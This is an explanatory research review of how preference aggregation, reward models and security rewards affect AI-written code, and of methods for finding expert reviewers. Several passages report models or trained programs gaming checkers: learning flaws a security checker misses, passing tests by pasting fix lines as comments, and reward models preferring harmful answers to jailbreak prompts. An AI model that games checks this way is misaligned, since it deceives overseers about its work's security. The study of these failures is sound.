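Distributional preference learning, or DPL, is an attempt by Siththaranjan and colleagues to keep some sign of disagreement inside the reward model. An ordinary reward model gives an answer one score. DPL estimates how widely the scores would vary across people and criteria. One version produces an average μ and a spread σ for each answer, and another assigns a probability to each of several possible scores. For the first version, the loss for one comparison is:

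```
loss = -log Φ( (μ_chosen - μ_rejected) / √(σ_chosen² + σ_rejected²) )
```

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and it converts the fraction into the probability that the chosen answer wins. More data may not shrink the spread, because people may really disagree.

The researchers tested DPL on a public Anthropic dataset of chatbot answers. People had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward models did not receive the criterion used in each comparison, so it was hidden context. The researchers then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. One answer in each pair was safe and the other gave the harmful help.

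| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Judged helpfulness correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, several possible scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
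| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

DPL alone did slightly worse than the ordinary model on jailbreaks. The improvement came from risk-averse scoring, which replaces an answer's average score with one near the bottom of its range, in this case the 1st percentile. For example, an answer with an average of 3 and a spread of 2 has a risk-averse score of about −1.7. An answer with an average of 2 and a spread of 0.5 scores about 0.8, so it ranks higher despite its lower average.

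DPL also detected that information was missing from the data. In the version with averages and spreads, the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model learned only from helpfulness data and 77 percent when it learned only from harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when it learned from both.

This test was much easier than recovering a lone security flag, because half of the comparisons concerned harm, whereas a specialist might make one in ten. DPL also needs each answer to appear in varied comparisons, or enough similar answers to learn from. If 90 percent of people prefer A to B and there is no other information, a lead of 1.28 with a combined spread of 1 fits the votes exactly as well as a lead of 12.8 with a combined spread of 10. It is also impossible to tell from the votes which answer is controversial.

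Zhang and colleagues tested the version with averages and spreads on ordinary disagreements between annotators. They measured how well each method predicted people's choices and how well it recognised seriously disputed pairs. On the second measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each cell gives results for both datasets.

| Method | Choices predicted correctly | Recognising disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
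| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66%, 68% | 0.46, 0.48 |
| Original DPL training | 53%, 57% | 0.55, 0.57 |
| Revised DPL training | 66%, 68% | 0.62, 0.58 |

The Bradley-Terry models favoured one answer as strongly in disputed pairs as in pairs on which people agreed. The original DPL training was somewhat better at detecting disputes but much worse at predicting choices. Zhang and colleagues fixed the poor predictions by also using ties and the strength of each preference, but even the revised training often failed to detect disputes. Since most disputes in these datasets concerned style, risk-averse scoring might also penalise a safe answer because people disagree about its length.

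### Do trained models keep minority judgments?

Even when the training data keeps every vote, the trained model may not use the minority votes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared three ways of training a classifier on social media posts that three people had each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. One classifier learned the majority label, and another learned the share of votes for each label. The third learned to predict how each of 106 annotators would label a post, then averaged those predictions.

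All three classifiers were about 80 to 83 percent accurate on posts where the annotators had agreed, but only 55 to 58 percent accurate on disputed posts. On disputed posts, they matched a minority annotator's label 29 to 31 percent of the time. Modelling individual annotators did make the classifier less confident when it was wrong about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Its average confidence on those mistakes was 50 percent, compared with 71 percent for the classifier that learned majority labels.

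The third method averaged the imitated annotators at the end, which may have erased minority views it had learned. The experiment also used only one dataset and BERT, a language model from 2018, and did not test a reward model. Whether a post is hateful is partly a matter of judgment, so the results do not show what would happen to a flag that anyone can check.

Whether a reviewer's objection is recorded also depends on the form of the question. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three AI answers was acceptable, instead of making them choose the best. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two answers had majority support, so keeping only the winner would have discarded at least one answer that most raters accepted. The sample was small, the prompts concerned cultural and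 social questions, and the researchers did not train a reward model. But their format would suit security reviews because it lets a reviewer reject every answer, whereas a specialist who must choose between two insecure functions can only say which is less bad.

### Could a few security comparisons be enough?

A reward model may not need a correct label on every pair. It starts from a language model trained on a great deal of text about security, so a few good examples might teach it to score secure code higher everywhere.

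Reward models do generalise. Wang and colleagues trained one only on questions in languages other than English, after telling annotators to skip tasks that required coding. It still judged code correctly 66.8 percent of the time on the RM-Bench test, slightly more often than a model trained only on the code comparisons (65.5 percent). Some knowledge about code evidently came from the original language model.

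But a reward model can also generalise from superficial features such as length and formatting. The code-only model was right on 94 percent of RM-Bench's easy questions, where the correct answer is also longer or more elaborately formatted. On the hard questions, where the incorrect answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, it was right 52.2 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. These questions covered several subjects and did not test security separately. Still, if reviewers prefer short functions and the short ones are often insecure, a reward model could learn to favour insecure code in projects that no reviewer has seen.

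The effect of the specialist's vote depends on how the other nine reviewers vote. If they choose at random between a secure and an insecure function, their votes cancel out on average. The specialist's vote then gives the secure function 55 percent of the total and a reward lead of 0.2 points. With enough comparisons, a model could learn this weak preference and apply it to new code. If the nine always choose the insecure function because it is shorter, the insecure function leads by 2.2 points. Suppose the model treats all such pairs alike and has 100 ordinary comparisons, of which the insecure function won 90. The secure function would then need more than 80 additional, correctly labelled comparisons to take the lead.

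A smaller number might work if the examples made it clear that security was the reason for the choice. The data would need to contain:

- pairs that differ in the flaw but have similar length and style
- pairs in which the secure function is shorter, as well as pairs in which it is longer
- safe code that looks dangerous, such as Flask's ready-made routine for serving files, so that the model does not learn to reject every use of a file name
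- labels from specialists or from tests that attempt the attack, without a vote that could reverse them
- a record of the criterion, so that the model can tell a judgment about security from one about readability.

The last item supplies part of the hidden context as an input. The models in the 2024 code-preference experiments also judged security better when given a criterion.

When a single score has to cover everything, other considerations can outweigh security even if the security labels are good. In the Anthropic data, half of the comparisons were about harm, yet the ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreaks. To find out how many security comparisons are enough, researchers would have to vary that number while keeping the rest of the data the same, then test the reward model on kinds of flaws absent from its training data.

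## Do models write insecure code, and does scoring security separately help?

Language models often write working code that an attacker can exploit. In most of the recent benchmarks described below, more than half of the working programs failed a security test. None of the benchmarks shows how much of this comes from training on majority preferences, because insecure code has several other plausible causes. Scoring security separately has brought small gains in small models, but a model trained this way can also learn to write flaws that its checker misses.

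### From Copilot to coding agents

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI code-completion tool, and found that about 40 percent of its programs were vulnerable. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) summarises this result and a later experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Developers who feel confident have less reason to ask a specialist for a review.

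Many early benchmarks searched the generated code for insecure patterns without checking whether it worked. A program that does nothing would pass such a search. Researchers now usually run two sets of tests on the same program, one that checks its normal functions and one that attacks it. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists several benchmarks that run both, although some recent benchmarks still test only security.

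### Code that works and code that resists attack

For *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write 392 backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. They tested whether each backend worked, then attacked it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code for 62 percent of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs.

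*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 requests for new features in real Python projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that was later repaired. The researchers gave coding agents (models that can read a project, edit its files and run its tests) requests that described only the feature. They then used tests from the repair, revised where necessary, to check whether the agent had made a similar mistake.

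The agent that most often produced working code, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, did so for 57.0 percent of the requests, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8 percent. One task was to write a password check for the web framework Django. The secure version takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately when there was no usable password, so an attacker could work out which usernames existed by timing the replies. Both versions would pass an ordinary test because both correctly refuse the login.

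*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that an agent using a newer model, GPT-5.4, produced working code for 93.0 percent of the tasks in the same benchmark, and code that was both working and secure for 28.5 percent. Both rates were higher than the older model's, but the gap between them grew from 45 to 65 percentage points.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench; Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 450 tasks, three from each of 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. An agent had to fill in a function, write a whole file or rebuild a larger part of the project. Hidden security tests then replayed an attack against the running program. Claude Fable 5 most often wrote code that both worked and was secure, doing so on 25.1 percent of the tasks. The other five models ranged from 16.4 to 24.7 percent.

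One task was to import settings from an uploaded file in YAML, a common text format. In simplified form, the important line looked like this:

```java
// Vulnerable
new Yaml().load(text);

// Secure
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text);
```

The vulnerable version lets the file specify a Java class, and the program then creates an object of that class, which an attacker can sometimes use to run commands. The model Kimi K3 wrote the vulnerable line. It also wrote 33 checks and fixed a problem with damaged files. Its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests.

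Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, removed the code around 144 known vulnerabilities and asked six models to write it again. They then attacked each result with a proof-of-concept exploit that had worked on the original flaw. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 32 models released between 2024 and 2026 on smaller tasks, 119 single functions from the CWEval benchmark. The table shows selected results.

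| Benchmark | Model | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| SusVibes | GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | 28.5% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| A.S.E 2.0 | Average of six models | 56.9% | 12.6% |
| CWEval | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% |

The gap between how often code works and how often it is also secure can be much smaller. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks. The code worked 94.2 percent of the time, and it both worked and was secure 86.7 percent of the time. On six tasks, none of the five attempts produced code that was both working and secure.

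These figures don't measure what share of all AI-written code is insecure, because the researchers chose tasks in which a security mistake was possible, and LSCBench favoured vulnerabilities with large, complicated fixes. The figures also don't show that people write safer code. Each SusVibes task is based on a mistake that human programmers made, so their original versions would all fail the security tests.

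A program that passes the tests can also have a flaw they do not cover. Yu and colleagues wrote extra versions of the attack for 40 of their tasks, and these broke 7.3 percent of the programs that had resisted the original attack.

Path traversal, the flaw in Function A, remains common. On CWEval, the best models from OpenAI and DeepSeek have become much better at avoiding it. But each of the other newest models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested still produced vulnerable code in at least half of its working programs in this category.

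### Could majority preferences be a cause?

Preference training is a plausible cause of insecure code, since ranking by Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers. But it cannot be the only cause. The model behind the first version of Copilot also wrote insecure code, and it learned mainly by predicting public code, before training on human preferences became common.

One rival explanation is that models copy insecure code. Security experts examined 120 failed attempts from LSCBench and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Models also copy from the project they are working on. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects and changed only whether similar code elsewhere in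 the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the target flaw in 91 percent of attempts when that code was secure and 42 percent when it was insecure. The average drop across five models was 35 percentage points.

Because the task stayed the same, this is strong evidence that nearby insecure code causes models to write more insecure code. Yu and colleagues found a smaller effect with a similar method. Adding one insecure example raised the share of programs that worked but were exploitable by 6.3 percentage points, while adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6. Preference training could make models copy nearby code more, since reviewers often like code that matches a project's style, but neither experiment tested that.

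Models may also write insecure code because the user didn't ask for security. Wu, Ge and colleagues reran four models with one added sentence asking for secure code.

| Model | Working and secure, ordinary request | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Three of the models could evidently avoid many flaws but did so only when asked, much like the human reviewers who noticed more when researchers mentioned security. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw they had introduced 69.9 percent of the time.

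Reminders do not always help this much. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a reminder raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by only 1.3 percentage points. Sonnet 5.5 gained 1.2 points on its 48 tasks, but its share of working programs fell by 5.4 points. The SusVibes agents had received a general reminder from the start. When Zhao and colleagues told the Claude agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid, its combined score rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 percent.

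Training on functional tests could also be responsible. Functions A and B would both pass such tests and earn the same reward, so training would not encourage the model to add the security check. Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest that the current focus on passing tests may explain their results, but they did not train models to find out. In this example, a majority vote would be worse because it would reward A over B, while a functional test would score them equally.

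A safe default in a library can also prevent insecure code without any change to the model. Some CWEval tasks ask a model to verify a digital signature on a message. Santos de Moura and colleagues found the relevant flaw in 73 percent of working Go programs but only 4 percent of working Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted signature method, so almost every model does.

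### An experiment that could isolate the cause

On tasks that all four models in their comparison could solve, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of secure solutions fell from 30.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 21.4 percent with Gemini 3 Pro. This fits the idea that later training favours function over security. But companies change the training data, the model and the training method at the same time, so comparing successive releases can't show whether human preferences, functional tests or something else caused the drop.

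A better experiment would start from one model and train several copies that differ in a single respect:

1. Collect pairs of working programs, some of which differ in a flaw that an attack can demonstrate. Have generalists and specialists compare them without a reminder about security.
2. Keep one copy of the model without preference training.
3. Train a second copy on the majority's choices.
4. Train a third copy on the same pairs, but let the attack decide the label whenever exactly one program is exploitable.
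5. Train a fourth copy without the pairs that differ in security, replacing them with other pairs so that the amount of training stays the same.
6. Give all the copies new tasks, including types of flaw that were absent from training, and test both function and security. Repeat the training several times to measure chance variation.

If the second copy wrote less secure code than the first, preference training would have made the model worse. If the fourth copy's code was as insecure as the second's, the votes on security would not be the main reason for the insecurity. If the third copy's code was much more secure than the second's, the way of settling disagreements would matter, even if some of the insecurity had other causes.

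The experiment should also vary the share of specialists among the annotators. If aggregation discards specialists' judgments, adding a few more should help little as long as the majority decides the label. Another version could reward passing functional tests instead of preferences, to compare the two explanations.

### Three ways to keep security separate

The simplest method is to add a second reward. One score measures how useful the code is, another measures its security, and the designers choose a weight *w*:

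```
total reward = usefulness + w × security
```

Suppose nine out of ten annotators prefer Function A, which gives it a lead of 2.2 points for usefulness. If A scores 0 for security and B scores 1, B wins only when the security weight *w* is greater than 2.2. With a lower weight, training would still favour the vulnerable function even though the security score is correct.

A constraint avoids this trade by limiting how often the model's code can be exploitable. For example, designers could look for the most useful model whose programs are exploitable in at most 1 percent of tests. During training, the algorithm can raise the weight *w* while the model exceeds the limit and lower it once the model meets the limit. Designers no longer have to guess the right weight, but they need to choose the limit and measure exploitability accurately. A checker that often raises false alarms would push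 the model away from good code.

Designers can also train on pairs of secure and insecure programs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the model more likely to write the preferred program and less likely to write the other, without a separate reward model. Nobody has to vote on these pairs if a test has already shown which program is vulnerable. The training still needs to protect functionality, because a model can learn to avoid an insecure operation by leaving out something the user needs.

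### SecCoderX and its guard against useless code

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, built a system with a separate security reward, called SecCoderX. It works in three steps:

1. A language model studies examples of vulnerable code and invents 24,000 realistic tasks, each likely to lead to a particular type of flaw.
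2. The researchers train a vulnerability reward model to judge whether a program contains that flaw.
3. The coding model attempts the tasks, and reinforcement learning rewards programs in which the reward model finds no flaw.

An empty program would pass the security check, so the system needs a guard against useless code. Writing functional tests for 24,000 tasks would be expensive. The researchers instead compare each program with what the original model wrote for the same task. Their formula is:

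```
total = format + security + length
        + security × length × (1 + similarity)
```

The format score is 1 if the answer is laid out correctly. The security score is 2 if the reward model detects no flaw and 0 if it detects one. The length score is 1 if the program is at most 30 percent shorter or 50 percent longer than the original, −0.5 if it is between 30 and 50 percent shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50 percent shorter or longer. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the structure of the two programs.

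The next table applies the formula to four invented cases, assuming correct formatting and a correct verdict on security.

| Program | Security | Length | Similarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original, with its flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repaired, with a similar length | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Function B, when the original was Function A | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | −5 |

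The guard works in the first three cases but fails in the last. Function A has two lines and Function B has five, so the formula penalizes the repair as too large a change. B scores lower than both the vulnerable original and an empty program. The same three extra lines would cause no penalty in a 30-line program. A short call to Flask's safe file-serving routine could fix the flaw without triggering the penalty.

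Wu, Du and colleagues tested SecCoderX on three small models with two benchmarks. They also tested SafeCoder, which trains on examples of secure code, and ProSec, which uses preference pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. Their main measure, the effective safety rate, scores a secure program by how well it works and gives an insecure program zero.

| Model | Before security training | SecCoderX | SafeCoder | ProSec |
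|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 20.0% | 21.9% | 17.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 28.4% | 31.9% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.5% | 35.8% | 20.2% | 20.5% |

The researchers describe SecCoderX's gain as about 10 percent, a relative increase equal to 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. The result is still useful because both older methods made all three models worse on this measure. For the largest model, the average functionality score fell from 57 to 37 percent after ProSec training but only to 56 percent after SecCoderX training.

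Removing the security reward lowered the largest model's safety rate by 6.0 percentage points. Removing the reward's length rule lowered it by almost as much, although that rule was meant to protect functionality. Removing the similarity rule lowered functionality by 5.6 points but raised the safety rate by 2.0, and the effective safety rate rose slightly.

### When the security reward never changes

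In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) scored code with a weighted sum of function (60 percent) and security (40 percent). Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns, supplied the security score. They evaluated four versions of a small model, each on 20 programming puzzles.

Bandit found nothing wrong with any of the programs, so each received the full 0.4 points for security. Adding the same amount to every score does not change which program scores highest. If the programs written during training were equally clean, the model learned nothing from the security reward. Puzzle solutions that read some numbers and print an answer have few chances to expose a password or open the wrong file.

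The perfect security scores are also weak evidence of the model's ability. Only 45 percent of the programs from the version without reinforcement learning were valid Python, yet all of them counted as secure. The best version passed at least one functional test on just one of the 20 puzzles. Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot and acknowledge that the security score did not distinguish between the versions.

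The formula could also score a program that gives wrong answers above one that works but is insecure. A program that runs and prints a wrong answer gets 0.6 for function, so if Bandit finds no fault, its total is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76. A program that passes every functional test but gets 0 for security totals only 0.6. Neither is fit to release, and which one training should prefer depends on what the designers want.

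Before training, a team can detect a constant reward by running the checker on programs with known flaws and on their repaired versions. If a flawed program and its repair receive the same score, the reward cannot teach the model to prefer the repair.

### A checker's blind spots

A separate security score is only as accurate as the method that produces it. Yu and colleagues compared static analysis, which inspects code without running it, with real attacks on 28,984 working programs. The static tools missed 40 percent of the programs that the attacks could exploit and flagged 27 percent of those they could not. Some of those flags may have been correct, since attacks can also miss flaws.

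If designers used these tools as a reward, 40 percent of the exploitable programs would score as well as secure ones. Training could also make the tools less sensitive on the model's code than they were in the original test, because a model that learns to avoid only the flaws the tools detect will produce a larger share of flaws they miss.

The results for ProSec and SafeCoder are one such warning. The CyberSecEval benchmark searches code for insecure patterns, while CWEval runs attacks against it. The table shows the share of programs from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B that passed each benchmark's security test.

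| Training | Pattern search | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None for security | 61.5% | 33.6% |
| SafeCoder | 67.9% | 19.5% |
| ProSec | 69.3% | 27.4% |
| SecCoderX | 69.4% | 38.7% |

SafeCoder and ProSec improved the first score but lowered the second, and the same happened with the other two models. Some of the decline probably came from programs that no longer ran properly. Either way, a team that relied on the pattern search would have concluded that training had made the code safer.

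SecCoderX's reward model also makes mistakes. On four collections of labelled code, it detected 81 percent of the vulnerable programs on average, but only 59 percent of its warnings were correct. It performs best when given the type of flaw to look for, which SecCoderX supplies. This makes the check more accurate but narrower. A program that avoids SQL injection could receive the full security reward even if it lets users read one another's records.

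Even tests that run the code can be unreliable. While building LSCBench, security experts found that many existing tests inspected the program's text, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comment. They rewrote the tests, then tried to fool them by pasting lines from the fix into the vulnerable code as comments. A usable security test had to reject this code, which was still vulnerable.

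Designers can reduce the risk by evaluating a model with a different checker from the one used in training. *SecureVibe* (2026) takes a similar approach, training on two sets of tasks and testing on two others, BaxBench and SusVibes. Testing for types of flaw that the training checker didn't cover is especially informative, because a model that has only learned to satisfy that checker has not learned to avoid them.

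Another option is to attack each program before accepting it. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, a system called FALCON looks for an input that breaks the agent's code, confirms that the input works and returns it to the agent, which repairs the code. This repeats for up to five rounds. The process improved security in every reported combination of model and agent software while largely preserving function. But the same model writes the code and looks for the attack, so a flaw it cannot recognize can remain after all five rounds.

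## How can reviewers whose flags deserve more weight be found?

Seniority is a poor guide to who notices security flaws, as the Chromium OS reviews showed. A team can instead find its specialists by looking for patterns in reviewers' answers or by testing reviewers on code with known flaws. Looking for patterns takes less work because nobody needs to know the right answers, but it can identify the wrong people when flaws are rare. Tests work better in that case, provided the test flaws are real and resemble the ones in everyday code.

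### Asking reviewers to predict the vote

People who know something unusual often know that it is unusual. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses this in a rule called surprisingly popular voting. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The winner is the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if most people chose something else.

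One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, since Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. The people who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore very high, and the actual vote fell short of it, so "no" won.

Here is how the rule could work for the file-serving function that lets users out of its folder:

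| | Flags the function? | Predicted share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist | Yes | 9% |
| Each of four generalists | No | 4% |
| All five together | 20% flag it | 5% on average |

"Flawed" received 20 percent of the votes, more than the predicted 5 percent. The rule therefore selects "flawed", although 80 percent of reviewers voted "sound".

Confidence ratings often fail to identify the right answer, though collecting them would be simpler. On the Philadelphia question, both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence ratings are not always enough, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They construct two questions with the same votes and confidence ratings but opposite correct answers.

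### How well the rule works

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge, where people usually predicted a nearly even split, so their predictions added little information to the votes.

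The art experiment most resembles security review, because people assumed expensive works were rare and tended to guess low. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000. A majority of them recognised this only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 percent to about 25 percent.

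Later results were less impressive. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments on predicting future events, with the hypothesis and main analyses registered in advance.

| Events | People | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All the students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
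| 216 football games | Top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US elections | Everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US elections | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 US elections | High scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better than the majority among people who had shown their knowledge in a quiz, and worse among people who described themselves as experts, but the differences amount to a few games or elections, so chance could explain them. An earlier football study also reported results for self-described experts, but Lee, Danileiko and Vi explain in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* that a coding error affected those results. If the rule works best with people who have passed a test, a team that uses it would still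 need a way to test its reviewers.

### Why rare flaws are difficult for the rule

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule always picks the answer best supported by the evidence, but only if the crowd is infinitely large and each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed. Everyone must also reason perfectly and know how often people would flag a flawed item and how often they would flag a sound one.

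Suppose a huge crowd meets these conditions, has one specialist for every four generalists, and has the same error rates and base rate as the earlier panel of five.

| | Actual share of flags | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed function | 24% | 4.0% |
| Sound function | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The rule classifies both functions correctly, but for the sound function the margin is less than half a percentage point. If reviewers underestimated their colleagues' false alarms and predicted 1.9 percent on average, the rule would classify every sound function as flawed. Even with perfect predictions, a sound function reviewed by only 100 people receives three or more flags about a third of the time, which is enough to exceed the prediction and have it classified as flawed.

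In a panel of five, one flag is already 20 percent of the vote, so any lone flag wins, whoever raised it. In the earlier panel, a lone flag has a 37 percent chance of being right if it comes from the specialist, but only a 1.6 percent chance if it comes from a generalist. The rule treats both flags alike because it lowers the number of votes needed without identifying the specialist.

Other researchers use people's predictions about the group to identify individual experts. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) proposes this for when people's past performance is unknown. *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who predict others' answers well are more likely to be accurate themselves. When code has few flaws, though, "nobody will object" is nearly always a good prediction, and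 a generalist can make it as easily as a specialist. A team would learn more by comparing predictions only for functions that somebody flagged.

### Looking for reviewers who agree

People who know the answers are more likely to agree with each other across a series of questions than people who are guessing. Li, Baba and Kashima introduced a method based on this idea in 2017, which Baba describes in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing*. The method combines several questions into one "hyper question" and takes a vote on the whole series of answers.

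In this invented example, two specialists and five guessers judge four functions as flawed (F) or sound (S).

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | F | S | F | S |
| Specialist 1 | F | S | F | S |
| Specialist 2 | F | S | F | S |
| Guesser 1 | S | S | S | F |
| Guesser 2 | S | S | F | S |
| Guesser 3 | S | F | S | S |
| Guesser 4 | S | F | F | F |
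| Guesser 5 | F | S | S | S |
| Majority | **S** | S | F | S |

An ordinary majority gets Function 1 wrong by four votes to three. With hyper questions, the calculation has three steps:

1. Form every possible group of three functions. Here there are four groups.
2. Take a vote on the series of answers to each group. For Functions 1, 2 and 3, both specialists answered F-S-F, and no two guessers gave the same series. F-S-F therefore wins with two votes. The specialists' series also wins in the other three groups.
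3. Count each winning series as one vote on each of its functions. Function 1 appears in three groups and receives three votes for "flawed", so the final answer is correct.

Kawase and colleagues use the same idea to pick out the experts themselves. Their method treats the reviewers as points in a network and links each pair according to how often they agree:

1. For each pair, count the matching answers and calculate how unlikely that many matches would be if the two agreed only as often as the average pair. The more unlikely it is, the stronger the link.
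2. Remove the reviewer whose links have the lowest total strength. Repeat until only one reviewer is left.
3. Look back at the group that remained at each stage and choose the one whose least connected member has the strongest links. This group is the "expert core".

A team can then take a majority vote within the core. A variant called Top-2 starts with the last two reviewers left in step 2 and accepts any answer they share. If they disagree, it adds the next-best reviewers one at a time until two agree.

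Kawase and colleagues tested these methods on six difficult quizzes, each with 20 to 36 questions and 36 to 111 participants. The table shows the share of questions each method answered correctly.

| Subject | Majority | Hyper questions | Majority within the core | Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 70% | 67% | 75% |
| English | 47% | 54% | 40% | 73% |
| Information technology | 76% | 83% | 76% | 80% |
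| Medicine | 67% | 85% | 97% | 94% |
| Pokémon | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Science | 55% | 61% | 65% | 90% |

Top-2 beat the majority in every subject, with an especially large gain in science. This is encouraging for groups in which a few people know much more than the rest. But the quizzes offered four to six answers per question, so random guessers seldom agreed. When the only choices are "flawed" and "sound", two random guessers agree half the time, so it takes more questions to tell them from experts.

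### When agreement points to the wrong people

Both methods fail if generalists share a mistaken belief. Suppose the five guessers had all learned the same faulty rule and answered S-F-S-S. Their series would get five votes and the specialists' series only two. The network method would also find the strongest links among those five.

Agreement is also misleading when nearly every function is sound. The next table uses the panel's rates again to show how often two reviewers would give the same verdict and how many functions they would both flag.

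| Pair | Same verdict | Both flag, out of 10,000 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Two generalists | 95.8% | 6 |
| Two specialists | 95.5% | 132 |
| One of each | 94.7% | 20 |

Generalists agree with one another slightly more often than specialists do, because they approve almost everything. A method that counts all matching verdicts would therefore tend to classify the generalists as experts. Hyper questions have the same problem. In a set of five functions, two generalists approve all five about 80 percent of the time, so "all sound" would usually be the most popular series.

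One remedy, shown in the last column, is to count only the functions that both reviewers flagged. Two specialists would share 132 flags, and two generalists only six. Even a lone specialist would stand out, sharing about 20 flags with each generalist. But this takes thousands of functions. Among 500, the specialist would share only about one flag with each generalist. The Dawid-Skene model uses the same information more fully, but it also needs enough flawed items to learn from.

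### Surprising votes among language models

Language models can easily answer thousands of questions, which makes patterns of agreement easier to measure. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often each pair of models agrees, then uses those rates to estimate how each model would answer, given the others' answers. The models aren't asked to predict one another's answers.

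Surprisingly popular voting did worse than a majority vote in this setting. In one example of how this happens, two models are always right and two others guess. On one question, both guessers choose the wrong answer, so the vote is tied. The rule discounts the good models' votes because their agreement is predictable. The guessers' votes are unpredictable, so the rule treats them as surprising and the wrong answer wins.

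Ai and colleagues therefore reverse the calculation. Their "inverse" rule compares each answer's votes with the support expected for it if the other models had answered differently. This rule picks the right answer in the tied example. In a simulation with two possible answers and four models that were 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent accurate, the inverse rule was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 85.1 percent for majority vote and 79.9 percent for the original rule.

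They also used the patterns of agreement to estimate each model's accuracy and weight its vote. This was usually the best method on real questions, but it did not correct most shared mistakes. On 13,886 exam questions where at least two of four strong models had chosen the same wrong answer, it was right 24.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.2 percent for the majority vote.

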